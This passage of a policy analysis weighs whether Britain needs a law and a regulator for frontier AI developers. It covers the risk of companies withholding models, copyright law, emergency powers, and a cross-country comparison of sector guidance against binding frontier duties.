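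Regulation creates a real risk that companies will withhold AI models from Britain. Google launched its Bard chatbot in Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after the Irish data protection authority raised concerns. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, so a company would give up less by leaving it. Relying on less capable models could leave British hospitals and banks worse off, particularly if they need the latest ones to find flaws in their software before attackers do.

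The danger depends heavily on what the law requires, though. The leading American developers still sell their models in the EU, where the AI Act already makes them assess systemic risks. If Britain asked for the same report that developers send to the AI Office, complying would take little extra work, and they would have little reason to leave the British market over it. A separate British testing regime that delayed every release by three months would give them a stronger reason to leave.

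After the United States restricted Anthropic's models in June, MPs warned of the risk of relying on allies for important technology, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*. That supports Reynolds's view that Britain is in a weak position, but it also means that Britain can lose access to AI models even if it avoids regulating them.

His other argument, that one country can't do much, is stronger for some powers than for others. A British order to withdraw a model would not stop an attacker abroad from using it to make a pathogen, and the resulting epidemic could reach Britain. Britain also could not easily force an American company to change how it contains its agents in California. No British body could fully own these risks. But a requirement to share test results could help even if Britain never blocked a model, because the health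 authorities could use any warning in the results to prepare.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, made a less convincing argument in the autumn. He said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacks the necessary data centres and its copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that this overstated the position. Developers can train on material they own or have licensed, and copyright owners usually enforce their rights by suing, so a developer who copies without permission risks having to pay damages.

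Like a borrowed reporting duty, copyright law is triggered by something unrelated to the danger. A developer that paid for every book could still lawfully train a model that helps people make weapons. When Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in Britain, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place there. British copyright law would likewise be unlikely to stop an American developer from training a dangerous model in the United States and offering it to British customers.

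### Whether Britain needs a new regulator

Britain could legislate without creating a regulator. In the United States, the Commerce Department used its existing powers to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. British ministers could take similar powers and act on AISI's advice.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* accepts that a regulator for frontier AI may eventually be needed, but notes that safety standards and the science behind them are immature. It describes a debate over whether to act soon or wait for a later bill, possibly with interim powers for ministers, and asks the government to set out a clear timetable. Waiting made more sense when no government had tried to regulate frontier developers. Britain could now copy parts of the European or Californian rules and improve them as evidence comes in. Because safety tests are still immature,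 a statute should leave their details to guidance that officials can change quickly.

If AISI became the regulator, developers might share less with it because its scientists could use findings against them, and some of those scientists may not want to become inspectors. The business committee wants to protect AISI's voluntary cooperation with developers and its access to talent. The simplest solution may be to keep AISI as the tester, give another body the power to order changes, and require AISI to report serious findings to that body.

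Giving ministers powers would be quicker than creating a regulator, but those powers are easier to misuse. A minister who wants investment from an AI company has a reason to overlook an awkward test result. A permanent regulator would be more independent and could build up experience, but its staff would supervise few companies and might become too close to them.

Emergencies are the best argument for giving the government some powers in advance. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" (quoted in Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*). Although the government's objection that a model would remain available abroad applies to emergency powers too, officials would want to shut off a company's British service within hours if an agent were attacking hospitals through it.

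### Did early sector rules cause the gap?

Britain had early sector guidance and still has no law on frontier developers. The guidance may be the reason, if ministers felt that existing regulators had AI under control and companies could argue that a new law would duplicate the regulators' work. Sector regulators might instead build up expertise that makes a frontier law easier to pass, or regulating sectors first may make no difference.

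If early sector rules crowded out frontier law, countries that had them should be less likely to regulate developers. The comparison below uses the earliest sector documents and the binding duties in force by late 2026.

| Jurisdiction | First sector document on AI | Binding duties on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | September 2018, health | None |
| European Union | January 2020, banking | Since August 2025 |
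| South Korea | November 2017, medical devices | Since January 2026, though no model met the conditions at the start |
| Chile and Nigeria | None on general-purpose AI in the study | None; one bill each |
| South Africa | None on general-purpose AI in the study | None |

South Korea's regulators began earlier than Britain's, yet South Korea passed an AI law. The EU also had sector guidance before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Chile, Nigeria and South Africa have no frontier law, even though they had no sector rules on general-purpose AI that could have hindered one.

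The full set of twenty jurisdictions points in the same direction. In the study, ten have sector documents on general-purpose AI and ten do not. Only South Korea, which has such documents, and the EU, which has none, have written their own binding duty on developers to evaluate a model, so the rate is one in ten in both groups. Counting France and Germany, which are subject to the EU's duty, keeps the rates equal, because France has a sector document and Germany has none. With so few frontier laws, this is weak evidence, and it shows which rules existed in 2026, not which came first. But it doesn't support the idea that sector rules prevent frontier laws.

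Draft bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria offer some support for crowding out. The bills would put demanding duties on developers, and the study found no sector documents on general-purpose AI in Chile, Kenya or Nigeria. A government without sector rules may have more reason to start with a general law. However, none of the bills has passed, and Brazil drafted its bill while also making binding rules for courts and elections.

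Britain's own history is more informative because it shows what ministers did over time. In 2023 the government chose existing regulators over a new statute, so reliance on them probably helped to delay a frontier law. But the next government promised one in 2024, when the same regulators were in place and some had already published guidance on AI. Their existence can't easily explain both the promise and the failure to keep it. By December 2026 Reynolds was citing access to foreign models, an argument that would apply just as well if Britain had no sector regulators.

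The government's wish for investment and growth may explain more. It could make a country prefer light sector guidance and reluctant to regulate developers, so the two would appear together without one causing the other. An expert on Canada similarly told Schwab and colleagues that the country prefers sector rules because it prioritises commercialising AI. Canada's proposed AI law died in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament, and the expert did not expect another economy-wide law.

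The evidence that sector regulators build capacity for frontier law is limited. New York put its new oversight office inside its financial regulator, and parts of the EU's Code resemble older guidance for banks. But the EU, South Korea and Britain gave their main work on frontier models to bodies other than sector regulators. Experience regulating credit models or scanners seems to help governments design procedures more than it helps them judge whether a model could teach someone to grow a virus.

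The third possibility, that the order itself makes little difference, fits the cases best. The EU differs from Britain because it decided to put duties on developers and has a market large enough to make them comply. South Korea also decided to impose duties, but while no model met the conditions for them, its position in practice was similar to Britain's.

Sector rules can still make the gap harder to see. A minister responsible for AI can point to sixteen official documents and a long list of active regulators, and an MP would have to read the documents closely to find that none puts a binding duty on the company that trained the model. Government papers would be a better test of crowding out than any comparison of dates. If they showed that officials dropped the promised bill because they believed the FCA or the MHRA had the problem covered, the case against early sector rules would be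 much stronger.
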